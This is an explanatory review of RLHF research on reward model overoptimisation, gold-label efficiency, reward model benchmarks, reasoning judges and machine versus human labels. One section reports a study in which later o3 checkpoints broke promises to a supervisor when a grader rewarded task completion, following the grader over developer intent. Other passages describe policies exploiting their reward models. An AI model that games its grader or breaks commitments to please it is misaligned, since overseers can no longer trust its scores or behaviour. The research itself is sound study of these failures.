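Real gains shrink with each round of training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. They collected labels on 1,000 instructions per round, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

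The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each time. Pooling gives the last reward model four times as many labels as the first, which would probably help even if none were fresh. But fresh labels also help when the total number of labels stays the same. Reward models trained only on the newest labels, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, also led to much better policies than the first round's model did.

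Training worked worst when each round continued from the previous round's policy, as the 2022 formula assumes. A policy that had over-optimized in an early round rarely recovered. These results aren't a clean test of the formula, because each round ran for 6,000 steps instead of stopping at its peak.

New gold labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model at intervals and weight each old pair by how much more likely the current policy is to write both answers than the starting model was:

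$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l|x)}$$

In the earlier tomato example, the log-probability of answer A had risen by 2 and answer B's had fallen by 1, so the pair's weight is $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7. If both had fallen by 3, the weight would be $e^{-6}$, or about 0.002. With enough labels, the reweighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current answers. But if the policy has changed a lot, a handful of pairs have nearly all the total weight, and the estimate becomes unstable. Reweighting also adds no information about kinds of answer missing from the old pairs.

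Some methods update the reward model without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, adjusts it using groups of answers from the current policy. This may keep the scores consistent on new answers, but it adds no outside evidence about which ones people would prefer.

Buying more labels at the start helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking the best of many answers whose gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. They prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

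$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Allowing more drift than the labels can support adds nothing to this limit, and risks over-optimization.

An experiment tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 labels. The best attainable gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. That quantity rises by 0.38 from 3,000 labels to 30,000, but by only 0.34 from 30,000 to 300,000. The pattern persisted when random choices changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a straight line. All the answers came from a fixed starting model, so the experiment doesn't show how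 useful labels on a changing policy's answers are.

Labels from a fixed labeller don't always become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model rewarded a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and an answer key supplied the gold labels. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. However, the run was short, and a persuasive style is less likely to mislead a judge on questions with an answer key than in open-ended chat.

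### D2PO: buying gold labels a few at a time

D2PO, short for discriminator-guided DPO, combines many silver labels with a small, steady supply of gold ones. The discriminator is a reward model. Singhal and colleagues first train both it and the policy on 1,600 gold pairs, then repeat these steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores both, and the higher score decides the silver label.
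3. The policy takes a DPO training step on the pair.
4. After a set number of pairs, the developer buys gold labels for a few of them, usually those with the closest scores.
5. The reward model trains on the new gold labels, and so does the policy.

The reward model never trains on its own silver labels, so it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. The researchers expected the reward model to need fewer gold labels than the policy, because judging an answer should be easier to learn than writing one.

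They tried D2PO on five tasks, one of them with two gold standards. None used people as gold.

| Task | Gold standard | Online gold labels | Silver labels per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique nouns | Number of different nouns in a short text | 1,000 | 16 |
| Word collector | Number of words used from a list of 30 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Contrastive distillation | How much likelier a larger language model finds the text than a smaller one does | 2,000 | 32 |
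| Arithmetic | Closeness to the correct written working | 2,000 | 16 |
| UltraFeedback chat | GPT-4's score from 1 to 5 | 500 | 13 |
| UltraFeedback chat | Eurus, a reward model | 3,000 | 16 |

On the first three tasks, D2PO reached a higher gold score than online DPO with gold labels alone, or the same score with fewer gold labels. It had no clear advantage in arithmetic. In the paper's main example, D2PO scored about 35 after 100 gold labels, while training on gold labels alone needed 300 to reach that score. The paper attributes this result to the word collector task, but that task has a maximum score of 30, so the figures probably belong to the noun task.

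Part of D2PO's advantage could come from the extra training steps that its plentiful silver labels allow. Singhal and colleagues checked this by training the gold-only method on each batch several times. On the word collector, its score rose from 12.1 with one pass to 16.2 with four, then fell to 2.1 with sixteen. Silver labels therefore help by adding new answers to learn from, which repeated training on the same few pairs can't do.

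The first three tasks used a model of only 125 million parameters. A high score on these tasks doesn't mean the answer is good. One model in the noun task, asked to create a time-tracking app, scored 40 with a string of nouns that began "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police Team".

#### How the reward model's accuracy changed

The researchers also tracked how often the reward model agreed with the gold standard on the current policy's answers. A static reward model lost accuracy on most of the artificial tasks, even when it had been trained on 50,000 gold labels. Its accuracy sometimes fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The decline was clearest on the word collector and arithmetic tasks.

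D2PO's refreshed reward model stayed above chance and sometimes improved, using only 2,600 to 5,600 gold labels in total. It was generally more accurate than its starting version on answers from the same stage of training, so harder pairs can't explain all of the static model's decline. In the chat task, where Eurus supplied the gold labels, refreshing helped less, and mainly early in training. The static model's collapse to chance may therefore happen mostly when small models are trained to maximize artificial scores.

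A few labels can be enough for a partial update. In a side experiment, the researchers updated reward models with 5 or 50 labels from early in training and tested them on slightly later answers. On the noun task, accuracy rose from 48% to 56% with both 5 and 50 labels. The tests were small and the accuracies were close to chance, and the researchers called the results inconclusive.

The policy can also serve as the labeller, because DPO gives it an implied reward for every answer. This removes the need for a separate labelling model but lets the policy's errors feed back into its own judgments. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on nouns and arithmetic and went poorly on the word collector, but it gave the best result on contrastive distillation. *CoAct* (2026) also combines self-labelled pairs with pairs sent out for gold labels, so it may face the same risk.

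#### Does D2PO improve realistic chat?

The chat experiments are the closest to ordinary use, but they provide the weakest evidence. They used UltraFeedback prompts to train a Llama-2-7B model. In one version, GPT-4 supplied 500 online gold labels, at a cost of $60 per run. D2PO scored higher than the alternatives under both GPT-4 and Eurus, but these gold standards had also guided its training.

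Length-controlled AlpacaEval offers a more independent check. The table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after the correction for length.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before online training | 7.34% |
| Online DPO, static reward model | 8.10% |
| Online DPO, gold labels only, from GPT-4 | 6.37% |
| D2PO, gold labels from GPT-4 | 8.26% |
| Online DPO, gold labels only, from Eurus | 10.43% |
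| D2PO, gold labels from Eurus | 6.34% |

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 8% has a standard error of about 1 point, so D2PO's gain of 0.92 points with GPT-4 labels could easily be chance. A static reward model did almost as well. The largest difference between methods came with Eurus supplying the gold labels, when D2PO finished 4 points, or about three standard errors, behind online DPO trained on gold labels alone.

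Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the results show no consistent pattern, but add that performance does not degrade. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where two of the five trained models score about a point below the starting model. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't establish whether performance declined. The researchers' explanation is that Eurus and similar reward models don't necessarily rank answers the way AlpacaEval does. If so, a higher score from one model judge doesn't guarantee that another model, let alone a person, would prefer the answer.

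### Which answers should get gold labels?

Later work has looked for ways to use gold labels more efficiently during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated its reward model after every 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels that all compared the starting model's answers. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but that extrapolates far beyond the data.

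The gold labels in this experiment came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same model was used to compute the final win rates, so the result shows that the method learns the reward model's preferences quickly, but not that it would learn people's preferences as quickly.

Some of the saving came from fresh labels alone, since online training on randomly chosen pairs also beat the ordinary method. The rest came from choosing which pairs to label. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair would win. The algorithm requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most.

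D2PO's rule of choosing the pairs with the closest scores sounds similar but can pick very different pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) defends the rule because near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative, but a reward model can also be certain that two answers are equally good. When a prompt in the DeepMind study asked for the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rule based on close scores might well pick the first pair, whose label would add little information. This may be why Singhal and colleagues found that their rule generally did no better than random choice, and did worse on contrastive distillation.

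*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from a third rule, which chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. The tests used online DPO on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as stand-ins for gold. Policies trained with the rule won no more often than those trained with random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did prevent some training failures in Gemma-2B, the policy most prone to them. These results don't contradict DeepMind's, because the DeepMind method measures uncertainty differently and also updates a separate reward model. For a developer without a separate reward model, random choice is a sensible default.

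The same experiments show that an over-optimized policy can still have a good win rate. When DeBERTa, a small and weak judge, supplied the training labels, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. DeBERTa also judged those comparisons, so the win rate couldn't reveal the damage. Oh and colleagues recommend reporting a test of general ability alongside the win rate.

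### When the policy learns what its grader rewards

In the experiments so far, a policy could drift toward outputs that the reward model scored wrongly without representing the reward model. Gao and colleagues set aside the possibility of a policy deliberately manipulating its proxy reward model, because their models were too weak to do so. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable of this.

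*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence of a related change in a much stronger model. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model acted on what its developers intended or on what its grader rewarded. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so they can't be distinguished by observing the model's ordinary behaviour.

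To create a conflict, they made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
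|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned to expect a reward for, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning.

To test whether later versions simply absorb documents better, the researchers ran 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents gave the grader a different preference from users or developers, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though not on every evaluation. When the preferences of users and developers conflicted and no grader was involved, the effect changed comparatively little, although better absorption should have increased both effects.

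The study is indirect evidence about policies that learn from preference labels, because the run was aimed at capabilities rather than chat preferences and the released o3 also had safety training. If such a policy did track its labeller's judgments in this way, updating the reward model with new labels from the same source would not remove the problem, because the policy would still be following that source's errors.

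Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86 points.

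## Does a more accurate labeller train a better model?

Developers can choose from more than a hundred public reward models. The surest way to compare them would be to train a policy with each one, but that would cost too much, so most developers look at accuracy on a benchmark instead. Wrong labels harm training, and very inaccurate reward models train bad policies. Among reasonably good reward models, though, benchmark accuracy often doesn't predict which will train the best policy.

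### How benchmarks score reward models

The most widely used benchmark, RewardBench, measures a reward model's accuracy on 2,985 preference pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. For the gold labels, two language models had to agree on which answers were factually accurate, programs checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, and the researchers verified every mathematics and safety item by hand.

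A sixth category contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It does better still if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, because a policy shouldn't learn that "red" is much better than "green".

The best reward model in the paper, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

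### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but PPO and similar algorithms also use their size. Take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) for each possible answer. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y) - \bar r\,\bigr]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ and $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly moves.

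Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Gold score | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

Reward model 1 orders all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67%. Both have an average score of 0.5. Reward model 1 raises the logit of A at a rate of 0.02/3, and reward model 2 raises it 20 times as fast, at 0.4/3. Reward model 2 also lowers the probability of B more than that of C, even though B is better. But at the start of training, it raises the policy's average gold score 12.5 times as fast as reward model 1 does.

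A different policy can reverse the result. If the policy never writes A and writes B and C equally often, reward model 1 slowly moves it towards B, while reward model 2 moves it towards C, the worst answer.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved general versions of both points. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average gold score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

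$$\bigl(\text{average reward variance}\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The second theorem says that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain. Another reward model that misorders almost every pair can achieve it quickly, because it scores one very good answer far above everything else. The third says that each of two reward models can be much the better teacher for some starting policies and much the worse for others. The first theorem applies to language models in general, and the other two to the simplified policy with one logit per answer.

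In the example, a developer could repair reward model 1 by multiplying its scores by 20. This does not work in general, because a reward model may already use its full range of scores to separate answers that the policy rarely writes. The theorems assume a fixed range for this reason.

The argument also doesn't apply to every use of a reward model. Ordinary DPO uses only the label, so reward model 1 would be the better labeller there because its labels are identical to the gold ones. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is also always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one.

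To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low reward variance. Training with the sixth raised the gold score much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from six reward models, one of them deliberately designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is usually unhelpful.

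For the first few passes, the policy improved faster with some of the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, the gold standard. With longer training, the gains from those models levelled off sooner than the gains from ArmoRM and could reverse.

In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best one to train with depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own scores rose the most during training. The gold score didn't rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. High variance makes training fast even if the policy isn't improving.

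### RewardBench 2 scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues checked whether their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how well reward models perform in use, and found that it does for best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in a set of standard tests. The models' average test results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the benchmark and best-of-N sampling both consist of picking the best of several answers.

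The results were different in training, where 17 reward models were each used to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Quality was measured with nine standard tests rather than by people, and the policy averaged 54.1 on them before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched, but trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
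| Three built on a different model | 69.5, 72.1, 72.6 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 |

Among the nine matched reward models, scoring an extra 19 points on the benchmark did not lead to a better policy. The second-lowest scorer, at 55.5, trained the best one. The reward models trained on flipped labels did much worse, and the worst of them lowered the policy's score by 16 points from where it started. Accuracy therefore matters a lot at the bottom of the benchmark's range but very little above about 50.

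The mismatched reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of all 17 at best-of-N sampling, yet PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy came from the same original Llama model but had different later training, so even fairly closely related models can be mismatched. Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained. They don't establish the cause, but they found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do, which may contribute.

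The table gives each policy's best checkpoint over a range of training settings. This hides any collapse later in training, which might have revealed differences between the nine matched reward models.

They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Nine policies rated by human voters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on the question because, unlike these two studies, it collected people's preferences between trained policies. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two kinds of gold label: 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena users on answers from 20 models, and right-or-wrong marks for 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts from tests with known solutions.

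One experiment used nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Arena. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring answer became the winner and a randomly chosen one became the loser. Each copy then trained on its 8,000 pairs with DPO. Everything except the reward model was the same for all nine.

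Arena users then compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models for six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 blind votes, about 2,030 per model. The table gives the resulting ratings, which have margins of error of about 10 points. The benchmark figures are for hard prompts and come from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the reward model matched. Rank correlation measures how closely its ranking of the 20 models agrees with the voters' ranking.

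| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| *None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | | | 1,178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
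| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

The choice of reward model affected how well the trained policy performed. The best policy led the worst by 44 points, which corresponds to winning 56% of decisive votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), produced no detectable improvement over the untrained model.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings best of all the measures Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories of prompt on which a reward model was weakest, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy on questions with known solutions predicted the ratings less well, and mathematics was the most useful subject. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but this is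 less worrying because all nine reward models had been picked for doing well on RewardBench.

A labeller's ability to rank finished models barely predicted the quality of the model trained with it, because errors that cancel out in a ranking still affect training. Skywork-Gemma-27B reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 models better than any of the other eight labellers, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the model trained with it was no better than the untrained one.

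The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models. By a standard calculation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and prompt category, and the best of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. OffsetBias-8B trained the fourth-best policy even though its accuracy, 59.1%, was slightly lower than the 59.8% of NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that, judging by its name, picks the longer answer.

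Accuracy was also more likely to matter in this experiment than in most. DPO ignores the size of the scores, so low reward variance could not hurt training. The pairs all came from the starting model, so the policy never trained on answers that exploited the reward model's errors. The benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Arena. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need something different from a reward model, and the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that it does.

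### Judges that reason before they answer

Generative reward models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which usually makes them more accurate. Raychev and colleagues tested whether this reasoning also improves the chat models trained with them.

The task was creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output the verdict directly through supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded whenever their reasoning ended in the gold judge's verdict.

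The reasoning judge matched the gold labels more often at every size. Each judge then provided the preference labels to train a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the pair was dropped if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those of other policies, and a Bradley-Terry fit converted the gold judge's verdicts into ratings.

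The table gives the lead of the answer-only judge's policy over the reasoning judge's policy, with each policy measured at its highest point.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in rating points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
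| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

Labels from the less accurate answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons. Each policy was trained only once, so repeating the training could give different leads.

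Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak late in training, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the last 140 steps, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This is the over-optimization described in the previous section.

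Another experiment compared checkpoints of one 4B reasoning judge, with accuracies from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a higher-rated policy than the final one with 82.3%. The last stretch of the judge's training made it better at labelling human-written stories but did not improve, and possibly worsened, the policy trained with it.

Bigger answer-only judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. A 4B policy's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B judge to 1,719 with a 14B judge. Among reasoning judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B model, at 1,507 against 1,451.

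#### Did the answer-only judges really train better writers?

The evidence that the stories were better is weak. The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share some preferences with the answer-only judges but not with the reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest this could happen if fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of the model they started from when they judge unfamiliar stories, but they did not test this.

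A second judge, a larger Qwen3 model with different instructions, compared the two kinds of policy on 80 prompts. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of them, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). Its disagreement with the gold judge is clearest when the two settings are separated. With 4B judges, the answer-only policy's lead of 135 points implies that the gold judge would prefer it about 68% of the time, but the second judge preferred it in only 17 of 40 cases (42.5%). With 14B judges, the implied figure is 82%, and the second judge preferred the answer-only policy in 25 of 40 cases (62.5%).

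With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line. A reader may like one such story but would notice the repetition after reading ten. Pairwise labels on separate prompts can't detect it, because no single comparison contains the repetition.

The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't establish that reasoning was the cause. It does show that, under one fixed gold standard, the set of judges that does better on a benchmark can produce worse models when used for training. That finding doesn't depend on whether the gold judge's preferences are good ones.

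### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for such reversals. They compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, while the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though rewards kept rising for both.

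The difference showed up in the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the better answer is sympathetic and also uses bullet points. A judge that prefers it for the bullet points gets the label right, but once the policy is writing its own answers, the same judge will reward bullet points with no sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons and check the judges' reasons against them. They found unsound reasons behind 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's, depending on the benchmark.

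Rewarding an 8B judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but a policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, slightly less than the 58.1 achieved with the original judge. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were sound gave almost the same accuracy, 89.8%, and a better policy, which averaged 59.7.

Across all the judges, the policy's results correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy and at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of its verdicts that were correct for sound reasons. The second range would probably be lower with more judges. It comes from only a handful, including the one whose policy collapsed, and a single extreme case can dominate a correlation in so small a group. A judge's written reasons also may not be what produced its verdict.

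### Which errors, and on which answers

These results can be reconciled with the experiments on flipped labels, where more errors reliably led to a worse policy, because those experiments changed only the number of errors. The pairs, the policy and the kind of error stayed the same. Two reward models from different developers can differ in all of these respects, and their accuracies are often close together. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% for the nine on Arena, and from 73% to 76% for Lai and colleagues' judges on one of the benchmarks. Over such a narrow range, other differences can easily outweigh the difference in error rate. Accuracy predicted the outcome well where the range was wide, as with the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels.

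For DPO, a short piece of algebra in Raychev and colleagues' paper shows how errors of the same number can do different harm. Let $\Delta$ be the bracket in the DPO loss, with the gold-preferred answer first. If $\ell_+$ is the loss with the correct label and $\ell_-$ the loss with the label flipped, then

$$\nabla \ell_- - \nabla \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

A wrong label changes the training step by an amount that depends on the pair. When the errors all fall on pairs of one kind, these changes add up, so systematic errors can do more harm than the same number of random ones.

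The labeller with the higher benchmark score can be the worse choice for training. Suppose 20% of the comparisons in a benchmark pair a good short answer with a padded long one. Labeller X gets all of those wrong and the rest right, so it scores 80%. Labeller Y makes random errors on a quarter of all pairs, so it scores 75%. A developer going by the benchmark would choose X. But training on X's labels teaches the policy to pad its answers, and if half of the policy's later pairs are of the padded kind, X's accuracy on the later pairs drops to 50% while Y's stays at 75%. If the policy never wrote padded answers, X would make no errors and would be the better choice.

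*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for PPO-style training. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have almost no effect. Wrong scores that are still below the policy's average usually have little effect either, since training moves the policy away from those answers anyway. The harmful errors are high scores for bad answers and middling scores for bad answers that the policy writes often. Those middling scores can hold back the policy's improvement even when they are too low for training to settle on those answers.

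Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. With correct scores, the policy first moves almost entirely to the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The proof assumes a simplified policy that treats the answers as having nothing in common. When the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may do no harm.

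Shang and colleagues turned this into a new accuracy measure that ignores an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four small policies, using ArmoRM for the gold scores. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much closer match between its scores and the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO, though for personalized answers.

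Benchmarks don't yet predict training results reliably, but a developer can use them to rule out bad reward models and then compare the rest on the policy's own answers. Labelling a few hundred new pairs of these answers shows how often each reward model is wrong on the kind of answers it will score in training, and reading the errors shows whether they have something in common. A short training run with each of the last two or three candidates tests what the labels don't measure, including whether the scores for different answers are far enough apart for the policy to learn from them.

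## When can machine labels replace human ones, and how are the two combined?

On several tasks, policies trained on machine labels have done about as well as those trained on human labels, and machine labels cost a small fraction as much. But most of the recent evidence relies on model judges, and human labels can improve a system in ways that more machine labels don't. Many developers therefore ask people to label a small share of the pairs and use those labels to check, correct or guide the machine labels.

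### Policies trained on each kind of label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of human and machine labels. The researchers used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to relabel public datasets that already had human labels. The model wrote out its reasoning and compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human ones. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a smaller model, and people judged the results.

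| Measure | Machine labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on machine labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split.

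The lead on harmlessness may be due as much to problems with the human labels as to the quality of the machine ones. The human labels came from Anthropic-HH, where Yeh and colleagues later found more doubtful labels for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

In more recent studies, a model usually judges the policies. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons, and the one trained on the original human labels won 51.0%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 59.2% and 59.4%. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two labellers are indistinguishable.

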